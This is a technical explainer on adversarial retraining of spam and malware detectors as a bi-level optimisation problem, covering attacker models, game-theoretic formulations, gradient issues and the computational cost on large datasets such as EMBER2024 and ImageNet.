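# Bi-level optimisation for adversarial retraining of classifiers, and its cost on large datasets

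## Detectors, evasion and retraining

A detector is a classifier that separates malicious inputs from legitimate ones, such as spam from ordinary email, malware from harmless programs, or stolen-card payments from honest purchases. Most modern detectors learn from past examples, and attackers have a strong incentive to study them. In adversarial retraining, the builders defend a detector by finding modified inputs that would evade it, adding them to the training data with the correct labels, and training again. But the new detector has new weaknesses, so the attacker's best modifications change with each retraining. This makes retraining a bi-level optimisation problem, in which one problem (finding the attacker's best modifications) is nested inside another (training the detector). Solving the inner problem repeatedly for many examples takes a lot of computation when the dataset is large.

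### Training a detector

A detector classifies an email or a program using a fixed-length list of q numbers, called features, computed from it. For an email, these may be yes/no values, one for each word in a vocabulary; for a program, they may describe the file size, the text strings inside it and the operating-system functions it calls. Each training example also has a label, such as 1 for malicious and 0 for legitimate, and N is the number of examples. Both q and N can be large. For example, the training set in *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for malware detectors, has N = 2,626,000 files, half of them malicious, with q = 2,568 features each.

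The detector itself is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, written together as w. Given the features of an input, the formula returns a score, often a probability that the input is malicious. A loss function ℓ turns the score and the true label into a penalty. With the common logarithmic loss, a detector that gives a malicious file a probability of 0.9 pays −ln 0.9, about 0.11, while one that gives the same file 0.1 pays about 2.3. Training means choosing w so that the average penalty over all N examples is small:

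L(w) = (1/N) × [ℓ(w, x₁, y₁) + ℓ(w, x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(w, x_N, y_N)]

Here xᵢ stands for the features of example i and yᵢ for its label.

Training programs usually lower L using its gradient, which gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The program moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. Going through all N examples for each small update would be wasteful, so the program uses a new small batch of examples each time. One trip through the whole dataset is a pass, or "epoch" in machine-learning papers, and E is the number of passes. With batches of 1,000, the EMBER2024 training set gives 2,626 updates per pass.

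Some detectors learn differently. Naive Bayes spam filters count how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The EMBER2024 baseline from Joyce and colleagues is a large collection of decision trees, whose output changes in steps rather than smoothly as the features change. With any method, someone must also set the score above which the detector raises an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. The EMBER2024 baseline catches 94.48% of the malicious test files at a threshold that flags 1% of the legitimate ones.

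### Evasion and poisoning

Minimising an average loss makes sense if the inputs a detector receives in use resemble its training data. An adversary deliberately breaks that resemblance. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training, for instance by planting examples in the data. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes the inputs to a detector that has already been trained. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that the detector misclassifies it. The evasion rate is the share of attacked malicious inputs that the detector fails to catch.

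A small change to a spam message can be enough to get it past a filter. Naveiro Flores (2020), in *Contribuciones a la Seguridad del Aprendizaje Automático*, trained a naive Bayes filter on a public email dataset and then added to each spam message one word that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam that the filter missed rose from 19% to 50%. The 50% is an average over 100 random splits of the data, and the share varied a good deal between splits.

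Results for malware are similar. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) described 3,799 Windows programs by 2,713 yes/no features, each recording whether a program lists a particular operating-system function. Their detector recognised 87.5% of the malware before the attack and 30% after it, although the attack only added entries to these lists. The dataset contains only 678 malicious programs, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The detector also missed one malicious program in eight before the attack, and an evasion rate computed over all the malware would count those misses along with the new ones.

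Adversarial retraining addresses evasion but not poisoning, in which the attacker interferes earlier, while the classifier is being trained. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks on spam classifiers to 2008. In a more recent form, the attacker plants a trigger. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) cites work in which researchers tampered with the training of malware classifiers so that the finished classifier would pass any malware carrying a chosen pattern. Evasion and poisoning can overlap when a detector keeps learning from the data it receives in operation, because attackers wrote some of that data.

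### What the attacker may change

An attacker who could change an input without limit could easily evade any classifier. Naveiro Flores gives the extreme case, in which the attacker changes a malicious input until it is indistinguishable from a legitimate one, but the result would probably be useless to the attacker. Every attack model therefore specifies which changes are permitted, and these depend on the kind of input.

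Attackers who alter images are usually limited to changing each pixel by a small amount, so that a person still sees the same picture. Within that limit, they can change the pixels in any way. Naveiro Flores used a simple attack of this sort to reduce a network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99% to 62%.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, say that malware differs from computer vision because altering a program without breaking it takes specific transformations. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) mention one such transformation, inserting instructions that never execute. Dautartas and colleagues distinguish between a modified file that is formally valid but will not run, one that runs but no longer does its harm, and one that keeps its full malicious function. Only the last is useful to an attacker. The need for a working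 program also complicates the defender's task, because an optimiser that works directly on the q features can produce a combination that no working program has. Dautartas and colleagues criticise an earlier attack, MalGAN, on these grounds, because it altered lists of features without showing that real files could be made to match them.

A spammer may add filler to an email or swap a word for a synonym, but must preserve the message so that the reader still understands the offer. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) opens with a similar example from fraud, in which fraudsters who learn that large transactions attract attention can make many small ones instead and still end up with the money.

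### What the attacker can see

In the white-box case, the attacker has full access to the detector, including its parameters. The attacker can use the same method that training uses to compute how the loss changes with the parameters, but apply it to the q features, and then move the input in a permitted direction that increases the loss. An attack usually takes several such steps, and K is the number of steps per example.

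A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the detector's output, which may be a score or just a label, "benign" or "malware". Tools that use only the label are typically slower and may succeed less often, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026). Biggio and Roli add that such an attacker always knows something about the detector. The attacker has to know at least what kind of features it uses, because adding instructions that never execute does nothing against a detector that monitors the program as it runs.

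Many realistic cases lie in between, and security researchers call them grey-box. Dautartas and colleagues studied an attacker who knows the detector's features and has similar training data but does not know its parameters. Their detector combines several kinds of classifier and has no usable gradient, so they trained a smooth substitute to imitate it and used the substitute's gradient to guide the attack.

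Defenders who attack their own detector already have white-box access to it. Biggio and Roli treat such tests as the worst case, an upper bound on the damage that a less informed attacker could do. But if the defender's attack misses changes that a patient outsider would find, the test underestimates that damage and the detector looks safer than it is. Naveiro Flores thinks that attackers almost never have full knowledge, except perhaps insiders, so a defender who prepares only for fully informed attackers may be spending effort on a rare threat.

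### Waiting for attacks or looking for them

Reactive defence means waiting for new attacks, labelling them and retraining. Biggio and Roli give image spam as an example. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and filter makers moved on to classifiers that learn from visual features.

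For the EMBER2024 benchmark, Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged in a new scan 30 or more days later. The study set the 30-day minimum, so it does not measure how long the products needed to detect the files. Nobody designed these files to evade the EMBER2024 baseline classifier, but it is still less accurate on them. Given a random malicious file and a random legitimate one, the baseline scores the legitimate file as more suspicious about 0.3% of the time on the ordinary test set, and about 4.6% of the time when the malicious file comes from this collection.

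In proactive defence, designers work out which attacks are plausible, simulate them, fix the weaknesses they find and repeat the process, all before release. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) claims only that this delays each step of the reactive arms race, because the adversary needs more time and skill to find the next weakness.

Adversarial retraining is the simplest form of the proactive method. The builders take a trained detector and pick m examples to attack, normally malicious ones. For each example, they search for up to K steps for a permitted change that gets it past the detector. They add the results to the N ordinary examples and train again for E passes. They run the whole cycle R times. If they attacked every malicious file in the EMBER2024 training set, m would be 1,313,000. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic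 adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, write the defender's loss as a sum over the ordinary examples plus a sum over m adversarial ones. They also point out that the filter is already in place when the spammer starts rewriting, so the spammer's best response depends on the filter, and this order of moves makes the problem bi-level.

A closely related method, adversarial training, attacks the examples in each small batch during training, so that every update uses attacked inputs. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on malware detectors, also uses that name for retraining, and counts the approach among the few defences that have held up consistently in experiments. A defender can only retrain on changes that the simulated attacker is allowed to make, so the protection may not extend to other kinds of attack. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports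 that adversarial training works against the older attacks on a program's raw bytes, and that newer attacks alter the program's control flow, the order in which its instructions run.

### Where the idea came from

Biggio and Roli trace the field to *Adversarial Classification*, in which Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The standard remedy at the time was to rebuild the classifier by hand whenever it stopped working. Dalvi and colleagues argued that methods for tracking slow changes in the data would be inadequate, because the adversary changes the data in response to the classifier.

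The adversary is a spammer trying to get past a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the filter's threshold, but leaves the message unchanged if those changes would cost more than its delivery is worth. The defended filter accounts for this strategy by estimating how likely it is that each incoming email is other spam in disguise. On a collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before any attack. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the defended filter missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the defence helped less, reducing misses from 408 to 164.

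These results assume that the defender has predicted the opponent exactly. Each side knows the other's costs and gains, and the spammer does what the filter expects. Naveiro and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic in security work, and Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* soon replaced it with an attacker who has to learn about the filter first.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, with the spammer studying the latest filter each time. In the version where spammers added words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Once spammers had used the words that looked most legitimate, those words became common in spam and stopped helping it get through. The spammers dropped them, so they appeared mostly in legitimate mail when the next filter was trained, and they looked legitimate again. A defender who retrains only against the latest attack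 can become vulnerable again to one that the previous round had blocked.

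## Why anticipating the attacker makes training a bi-level problem

A defender can work out how the attacker would respond to each candidate detector and choose the one that does best after that response, instead of preparing for the last attack. For example, suppose a filter scores every message and flags those that score t or more. Three legitimate messages score 0, 1 and 2, and three spam messages score 4, 5 and 6. The spammer can lower the score of any spam message by up to 2.5, for instance by adding harmless words. Legitimate senders don't change their messages.

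Ordinary training uses only the original scores. Any threshold above 2 and no higher than 4 separates the two groups perfectly, and t = 3, halfway between them, is the natural choice. But the spammer can lower the spam scores to 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so two of the three messages get through at t = 3. With t = 2.25 only one gets through, and the filter still flags no legitimate mail. Nothing in the original data favours 2.25 over 3, so the defender has a reason to prefer it only after working out what the spammer will do.

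| Threshold | Legitimate messages flagged | Spam messages let through | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < t ≤ 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 < t ≤ 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 < t ≤ 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 < t ≤ 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 < t ≤ 3.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| t > 3.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The best thresholds still make one error, because t must be 1.5 or lower to catch all the spam and above 2 to let through all the legitimate mail. These thresholds lie in two separate ranges with a worse range between them, so even this tiny problem is awkward for a method that improves t in small steps.

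### The two problems side by side

In general, the defender chooses the parameters w, and the attacker chooses changes δ₁, …, δ_m to m malicious inputs z₁, …, z_m. The defender's loss is ℓ, as before. The attacker has a separate loss, a, which is low when an attack succeeds with little effort.

| | Upper-level problem | Lower-level problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who solves it | The defender | The attacker |
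| Choice | Parameters w | Changes δ = (δ₁, …, δ_m) |
| Quantity to minimise | F(w, δ) = sum of ℓ(w, xᵢ, yᵢ) over the N ordinary examples + sum of ℓ(w, zⱼ + δⱼ, 1) over the m attacked ones | f(w, δ) = sum of a(w, zⱼ, δⱼ) over the m attacked inputs |
| Limits | Usually none | Only permitted changes |
| What the solver knows | How the attacker will respond to any w | The detector's actual w |

A solution of the lower-level problem for one fixed detector is a best response, written δ*(w). The whole problem is then:

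minimise F(w, δ*(w)) over w, where δ*(w) minimises f(w, δ) over the permitted changes δ

The problem is difficult because the attacker's changes, δ*(w), depend on w. If they were fixed, the defender would have an ordinary training problem with m extra examples. Instead, adjusting w can alter those examples, and the defender has to solve the attacker's problem again to find out how. In the spam example, w is the threshold t and each δⱼ is a reduction of between 0 and 2.5.

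The defender does not need a formula for the attacker's aims, as long as there is some way to find the attacker's response. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) treats the attack as an external program that takes the current classifier and returns changed inputs. The training method does not use the attacker's loss.

The attacker's changes still need limits, as *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) shows. In its example, a filter was trained to recognise a spam email telling the reader that an account had been compromised. Rewording the email to say that the account was in danger got it past the filter, with an attacker's loss of 0.869. A string of meaningless letters gave the attacker a lower, and so better, loss of 0.443. An unrestricted attacker would therefore send gibberish, and the defender would train against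 it. To prevent this, the paper requires a minimum similarity to the original email. On a scale where 1 means identical in direction, the reworded email scored 0.992 and the gibberish 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 would permit the first and exclude the second.

### Who moves first

The defender moves first, because the filter is already running when the spammer responds. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before replying. In some earlier models, the attacker led. This order makes the defender's task much easier, because the defender can train on the transformed data, but it requires the attacker to reveal the attack before the defender chooses a filter.

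The two sides could also move at the same time. The usual solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, say that this model fits better when the defender can add every observed attack to the training data and update the detector, so that the game repeats. But if there are several equilibria, a defender who prepares for one while the attacker plays another may do arbitrarily badly.

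The leader-follower model also makes the doubtful assumption that the attacker is white-box, meaning they know the classifier in full. Brückner and colleagues call this a pessimistic approximation, because email providers and card companies don't publish full descriptions of their defences.

### When the two losses are exact opposites

Suppose the attacker wants only to make the defender's loss as large as possible, so that a = −ℓ. Minimising the attacker's loss is then the same as maximising the defender's, and the two problems merge into one expression:

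minimise over w the maximum over permitted δ of F(w, δ)

This is the min-max problem, a special case of the bi-level one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the basis for training robust neural networks. Its attraction is the guarantee that if the loss is small even at the maximum, no permitted change can fool the network. The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, which is hard to find when the classifier is a neural network.

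This scheme can include a limit on the size of the changes, because the limit only restricts the set from which the attacker chooses. But a penalty for each change increases the attacker's loss without reducing the defender's, so the two losses are no longer exact opposites, as the scheme requires them to be.

Brückner and Scheffer argue that the attacker's and defender's losses are seldom exact opposites in practice. A fraudster who uses stolen account details wants to maximise profit, while the email provider wants to catch nearly all spam and flag almost no legitimate mail. These aims conflict, but the fraudster gains nothing when the filter flags somebody else's newsletter, which the provider counts as a serious error. If the defender assumes an opponent who values every such error, the filter will guard against attacks that nobody would bother to make, and may be worse at stopping the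 ones that people do make.

In Brückner and Scheffer's spam model, a single player stands for all senders of email, honest and dishonest. The player's loss is ln(1 + eˢ), where s is the score of the message. This loss rises with the score whether or not the message is spam, because both kinds of sender want their messages delivered. If the player's loss were instead the exact opposite of the filter's, the player would also make legitimate messages look like spam, since that hurts the filter too. With the smallest penalty for changes that they tried, the simulated sender added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, but added only 1.4 to each legitimate message and deleted 1.6.

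They also compared filters on four collections of real email. They trained each filter on 400 early messages and tested it on later ones, split into 20 successive periods per collection. In the 80 comparisons, the filter that assumed the sender wanted messages delivered was significantly better than the worst-case filter in 48 and significantly worse in 9. This supports their argument indirectly, because the test emails were historical and the spammers were not responding to these filters. The experiment measures how well each filter coped with several years of change in spam. On the one collection where they varied the amount of training data, up to 3,200 messages, the advantage of the game-theoretic filters shrank as the data grew.

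House prices give a clearer example of unequal losses. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, consider a homeowner who misreports the distance to the nearest station to get a higher valuation. The surveyor's loss is the squared difference between the valuation and the true price, while the homeowner's is the squared difference between the valuation and a target somewhat above the true price. In a min-max model, a valuation £50,000 too low would suit the homeowner as well as one £50,000 too high, even though the homeowner wants a higher valuation.

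The attacker's and defender's losses can differ even if the attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible, because training losses are smooth substitutes for a count of errors. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) keeps the usual training loss for the defender but has the attacker maximise the margin by which some wrong class outscores the right one, solving a separate problem for each wrong class. A detector has only one wrong class, and its logarithmic loss always increases with that margin, so maximising the margin and maximising the loss lead to the same change to the input.

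### Ties in the attacker's choice

An attacker may have several best responses to the same detector, and the defender has to assume something about which one the attacker will pick. In the optimistic version of the problem, the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender. In the pessimistic version, the attacker picks the worst. If S(w) is the set of best responses to w, the pessimistic problem is:

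minimise over w the maximum of F(w, δ) over all δ in S(w)

The threshold example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the spammer cares only whether a message gets through, while the defender's training loss for a missed message is its distance below the threshold. At t = 3, the spammer is equally happy for the spam that began at 4 to finish anywhere from 1.5 to just under 3, and for the spam that began at 5 to finish anywhere from 2.5 to just under 3. On the optimistic assumption, both messages stop just below the threshold and the defender's total loss is almost zero. On the pessimistic assumption, they finish at 1.5 and 2.5, and the total loss is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. At t = 2.25, the optimistic loss is again almost zero and the pessimistic loss is 0.75. An optimistic defender therefore has almost no reason to lower the threshold from 3 to 2.25, even though doing so would stop one of the two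 messages.

Optimism is reasonable if the lower-level player has a reason to cooperate. Benfield and colleagues use the pessimistic version in their 2024 model because a spammer has no such reason. Brückner and Scheffer also write their problem pessimistically, but they penalise the sender for the squared distance that each message moves. With a suitable loss, this makes the sender's best response unique in the space where they measure the distance, so the choice between optimism and pessimism no longer matters. Benfield and colleagues do not assume that the best response is unique, which makes their problem harder to solve (the methods are covered in "Solving both levels together as one problem").

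Some ties do not hurt the defender, however. The attacker in the 2024 model chooses the settings of a random message generator. Benfield and colleagues prove that different settings can be equally good for the attacker by constructing two that produce exactly the same message, and so the same loss for the defender. In the email classifier from their 2025 paper, both losses depend on a message only through its score, and the spammer always prefers a lower score. Tied messages therefore have equal scores and give the defender the same loss. Pessimism changes the value of the problem only if the attacker is indifferent between inputs that give the defender different losses. This cannot happen in a min-max problem, because the attacker's objective is to maximise the defender's loss.

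### The gradient when the attacker reacts

To improve w in small steps, the defender needs to know how F(w, δ*(w)) changes with w. It changes for two reasons: the detector scores the same inputs differently, and the attacker sends different inputs. If the best response is unique and changes smoothly, the chain rule gives a term for each:

dF/dw = ∂F/∂w + (dδ*/dw)ᵀ ∂F/∂δ

The first term is the direct gradient, which ordinary training on the attacked inputs would use. The second is the implicit gradient. It multiplies the attacker's reaction, dδ*/dw, by how much a change in the attack changes the defender's loss. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) derives the same formula for neural networks, but uses "implicit gradient" for dδ*/dw alone.

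For the spam message that began with a score of 4, with the threshold t = 3, the defender can use the smooth loss ln(1 + eᵗ⁻ˢ), where s is the score after the attack. A min-max attacker always lowers the score by the full 2.5, so s = 1.5 and the loss is about 1.70. The direct term is about 0.82, so lowering the threshold slightly would reduce the loss at that rate. The attacker's move does not depend on t, so the reaction is zero and the direct term is the whole gradient.

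Now suppose the spammer wants to make as few changes as delivery requires, as in the game of Dalvi and colleagues. The message's score ends up almost exactly at the threshold, so we can take s = t, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The direct term is 0.5, but if the defender lowers t, the spammer lowers s by the same amount, which contributes −0.5. The total is zero. A defender who used only the direct term would lower the threshold expecting a smaller loss on this message, but the loss would stay the same until t reached 1.5. At that point the spammer can no longer get the message through and so leaves its score at 4, and the loss drops abruptly from 0.69 to 0.08. A gradient calculated at t = 3 cannot be used to predict this drop. Brückner and Scheffer identify such limits on the attacker as the main source of difficulty in bi-level problems, because they generally stop the best response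 from changing smoothly with w.

### Danskin's theorem

In a min-max problem the reaction term is zero even if the attacker reacts, whereas in the first case it vanished because the attacker did not react. This follows from Danskin's theorem (1967). Let M(w) be the defender's loss after the worst permitted attack, and let δ* be that attack for the current w. If the defender changes w, the attacker can always keep using δ*, so the curve of M against w never falls below the curve of the loss from the fixed attack δ*. The two curves touch at the current w. Two smooth curves that touch without crossing have the same slope at that point, so the defender can find the gradient of M by treating the attack as fixed.

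The argument fails when the losses differ, because the attacker's best response is then not the worst case for the defender. A change in w may cause the attacker to switch to an attack that hurts the defender less than the old one would have, as happened with the spammer who stopped at the threshold.

The theorem, as stated in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), requires the set of permitted changes to be closed and bounded, and the loss and its derivative in w to be continuous. If the loss is also convex in w (its graph curves upwards like a bowl), the gradient at any worst attack is a subgradient of M, the slope of a line that touches the graph of M from below. The loss of a neural network is not convex in w, but the simple formula still holds wherever the worst attack is unique. Where there are several worst attacks, M can have a corner and no single gradient,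 as *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) explains.

So ties affect the gradient even in a min-max problem, although they don't change the defender's current loss. Suppose two attacks are equally damaging, one because the detector gives a certain word too little weight and the other because it gives the same word too much. If the defender raises the weight to counter the first attack, the second becomes more effective, so the attacker uses it and the loss rises when it should have fallen. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 method, Danskin's Descent Direction, that addresses this by collecting several worst attacks for each update and looking for a direction that accounts for all of them.

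A more common problem is that nobody finds the exact worst attack on a neural network. Trainers usually run only a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a gradient attack that brings the input back within the limits after each step. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to such training, but reports that the training works well in practice against the kind of attack it uses. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), an attack much weaker than the worst one can send the defender's update in a misleading direction.

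Mądry and colleagues give some reason to think that PGD comes close enough. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, without extreme outliers. They could not rule out a much worse attack that following gradients would not find. The final images were also far apart, which suggests that near-ties between attacks are common in these networks. The experiment therefore suggests that a single PGD attack is adequate for measuring the loss, but it also gives reason to worry about relying on a single attack to compute the gradient.

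Zhang and colleagues call the dependence on dδ*/dw the "fingerprint" of bi-level optimisation, and say it separates their method from ordinary adversarial training even when the attacker's loss is exactly −ℓ. This would contradict Danskin's theorem if the attacker's best response were exact and unique, but the fast methods they study take only one attack step. They show that this step exactly solves a simplified lower-level problem, which replaces the attacker's true loss with a linear approximation and a penalty for distance. An attacker who solves the simplified problem no longer maximises the defender's loss, so the reaction term can be nonzero. The section "Gradients that include the attacker's reaction" discusses whether the term is worth computing in practice.

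### Not knowing what the attacker wants

Everything so far assumes that the defender knows the attacker's loss and limits, which Naveiro and colleagues reject as unrealistic. This is separate from how much the attacker knows about the detector. For example, a spammer may have tested a filter thoroughly while the filter's owner has no idea what a delivered message is worth to the spammer.

In adversarial risk analysis, the defender puts a probability distribution over the attacker's aims and beliefs. Suppose a spammer gains 1 from a delivered message and believes that changing two words gives a 50% chance of delivery, while changing five gives a 90% chance. If each changed word reduces the expected gain by 0.10, the expected gains are 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the spammer changes five. If each word reduces it by 0.15, the expected gains are 0.20 and 0.15, so the spammer changes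 two. A defender who thinks the two reductions are equally likely should expect each attack half the time. In realistic cases, the defender draws many possible sets of gains and beliefs at random, solves the attacker's problem for each, and counts how often each attack is best.

The defender uses these probabilities to classify each message that arrives. For every original message that some attack could have turned into the one received, the filter multiplies how common the original is in spam by the probability that the spammer would make that change, then adds up the results. It compares the total with the probability of receiving the message from a legitimate sender, allowing for how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If the defender knew everything about the attacker, one attack on each message would have probability 1 and the rest 0, as in the game of Dalvi and colleagues.

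Uncertainty about the attacker can also change which detector is best. In the threshold example, suppose the spammer's limit is equally likely to be 1 or 2.5. At t = 2.25, the filter makes no errors if the limit is 1 and one error if it is 2.5, for an average of 0.5. At t = 1.5, it flags one legitimate message in both cases, for an average of 1. The two thresholds were equally good against a spammer known to have a limit of 2.5, but a defender who allows for a weaker spammer should choose 2.25.

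Adversarial risk analysis still requires assumptions about the attacker. The defender has to choose the distributions, often with little evidence, and the simulation will never include a type of attacker that has probability zero in them. The method also adds computation, because the defender has to solve the attacker's problem once for every random draw instead of once for each message.

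## How the cost grows with the size of the dataset

Preparing for an attacker takes roughly the computation for one attack multiplied by the number of attacks, plus the computation for training on the results. The computation for one attack depends on the detector and the kind of input. The number of attacks depends on the size of the dataset and how often the defender repeats them.

### The price of one attack

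If the detector is a neural network, the usual attack is PGD. The attacker picks a limit ε on the change to any one feature, a step size α and a number of steps K. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, give the algorithm, which for an example x with label y runs as follows:

1. Set the change δ to zero, or to random values between −ε and ε.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss ℓ(w, x + δ, y) with respect to δ.
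3. Add α to each component of δ where g is positive, and subtract α where g is negative.
4. Reset any component above ε to ε, and any component below −ε to −ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run K times.

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) uses a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255, a step size of α = 2/255 and K = 10 steps for images. If the change to a pixel starts at zero, it reaches the limit after four steps in the same direction. The other six steps let it reverse if the gradient changes sign.

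Almost all the computation is in step 2, where the program runs the network forwards to get the loss and backwards to get the gradient. These two runs together are one gradient computation. A K-step attack needs K gradient computations, however many features it changes, because one backward run gives the slope for all q features. Each computation takes longer with larger inputs and larger networks, and trying several random starting points multiplies the number of computations by the number of starts. Wong and colleagues test a finished network with 50 steps from each of 10 starts, which takes 500 gradient computations per image.

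A black-box attacker has no access to the classifier's gradient. Estimating it by changing each feature slightly in turn would take q + 1 queries, or 2,569 for a file in the EMBER2024 format, and would usually fail against decision trees, whose output changes in steps. Practical tools such as GAMMA search instead. GAMMA copies pieces of harmless programs into the malware, scores a set of candidate mixtures, keeps the best, recombines them with some random alterations and scores the results again. In *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection*, Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues (2023) allowed GAMMA 500 queries per file. They also tested Gym-malware, in which an agent trained by trial and error picks up to 10 edits, such as renaming a section of the file or compressing the program.

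Trying every combination of changes is rarely possible. The detector of Dautartas and colleagues had 2,713 yes/no features, and there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose five of them. If a detector only adds up a weight for each feature, the attacker can sort the weights and take the five that help most. In other detectors, the features may interact. A greedy search, which tries every feature, keeps the best one and repeats, needs at most 13,565 queries for five changes, but it can miss a pair of changes that work only together. Program edits also produce too many combinations to try. Louthánová and colleagues list nine kinds of edit for Gym-malware, which allow about 3.5 billion sequences of ten, not counting the choice of which bytes to insert.

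Checking that a changed program still works takes additional time. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* skips this check, relying instead on tools designed to preserve the program's function, and notes that some of the resulting files may be faulty. One of the tools, Pesidious, returned the same output for different inputs 2,475 times and returned the input unchanged 502 times. Comparing files catches those errors, but checking behaviour requires running each program in isolation and watching what it does. If that took two minutes per file, 100,000 files would need 139 machine-days. A defender can save time by checking only the files that evade the detector, but must search again whenever one of them is broken.

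### Attacks inside training

Ordinary training needs one gradient computation per example in each pass over the data, so E passes cost E·N. Adversarial training adds K computations per example to find the attack, and still needs one more to update the parameters:

cost of adversarial training = E·N·(K + 1) gradient computations

ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,281,167 training images. Over 90 passes, ordinary training takes about 115 million gradient computations, and adversarial training with K = 10 takes about 1.27 billion. Both counts are proportional to the number of images, N, so doubling N doubles both and leaves the ratio at 11. The extra computation also doubles, so adversarial training is harder to carry out on a large dataset, even though its efficiency relative to ordinary training does not change.

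If the builders attack only the m malicious examples and also train on all N unmodified examples, the total computation is E·[N + m·(K + 1)]. With K = 10, training a neural network this way on the EMBER2024 files, half of which are malicious, would take 6.5 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Measured times support the linear formula, although the multiplier is usually smaller than predicted. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports training times for networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Ordinary training took 811 minutes, training with two attack steps took 2,053, and training with seven took 5,157. Both increases work out to about 621 minutes per extra step, so the time grew linearly with K. But each step added only 77% of the ordinary training time, perhaps because some work, such as loading the images, happens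 only once per batch. Seven-step training therefore took 6.4 times as long as ordinary training, compared with the 8 times that the formula predicts.

The multiplier also stays about the same when the dataset changes. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares the training times of PGD and one-step attacks under the same settings. On CIFAR-10, PGD training took 6,954 seconds and one-step training took 1,996. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has twice as many images, they took 28,575 and 8,109 seconds. PGD training took about 3.5 times as long on both datasets. Training times roughly quadrupled rather than doubled because Tiny-ImageNet's images have four times as many pixels and the network was slightly different, so each gradient computation took longer.

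Gradient counts are less reliable for predicting how much time a shortcut will save. Ye and colleagues attacked only a quarter of each batch and also trained on the whole batch unchanged. By the formula, this needs 3.75 gradient computations per example instead of 11, a saving of about two-thirds. The measured time on CIFAR-10 fell by only 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes. Ye and colleagues describe this as nearly a twofold reduction, but the full method took only 1.29 times as long. Part of the shortfall may be due to the time spent choosing which examples to attack and the lower efficiency of graphics processors on small batches.

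### Retraining in rounds

In adversarial retraining, the defender attacks a finished detector, so the number of attacks does not depend on E. Over R rounds there are R·m attacks, each with its own search and checks. If the defender keeps all the earlier adversarial examples, the training set grows by m each round. The number of examples in each pass, added up over all the rounds, is then:

(N + m) + (N + 2m) + … + (N + R·m) = R·N + m·R(R + 1)/2

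Multiplying this sum by E gives the number of gradient computations for training, excluding those for the original detector. The total is linear in N if m is a fixed share of N, but its second term grows with the square of the number of rounds. If the defender attacks all 1,313,000 malicious files in the EMBER2024 training set, the two terms are equal after three rounds. After ten rounds, the sum is 98.5 million examples, nearly three-quarters of them adversarial.

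Keeping only the latest attacks would reduce the ten-round total to 39.4 million, but the defender would risk the alternation that Dalvi and colleagues observed.

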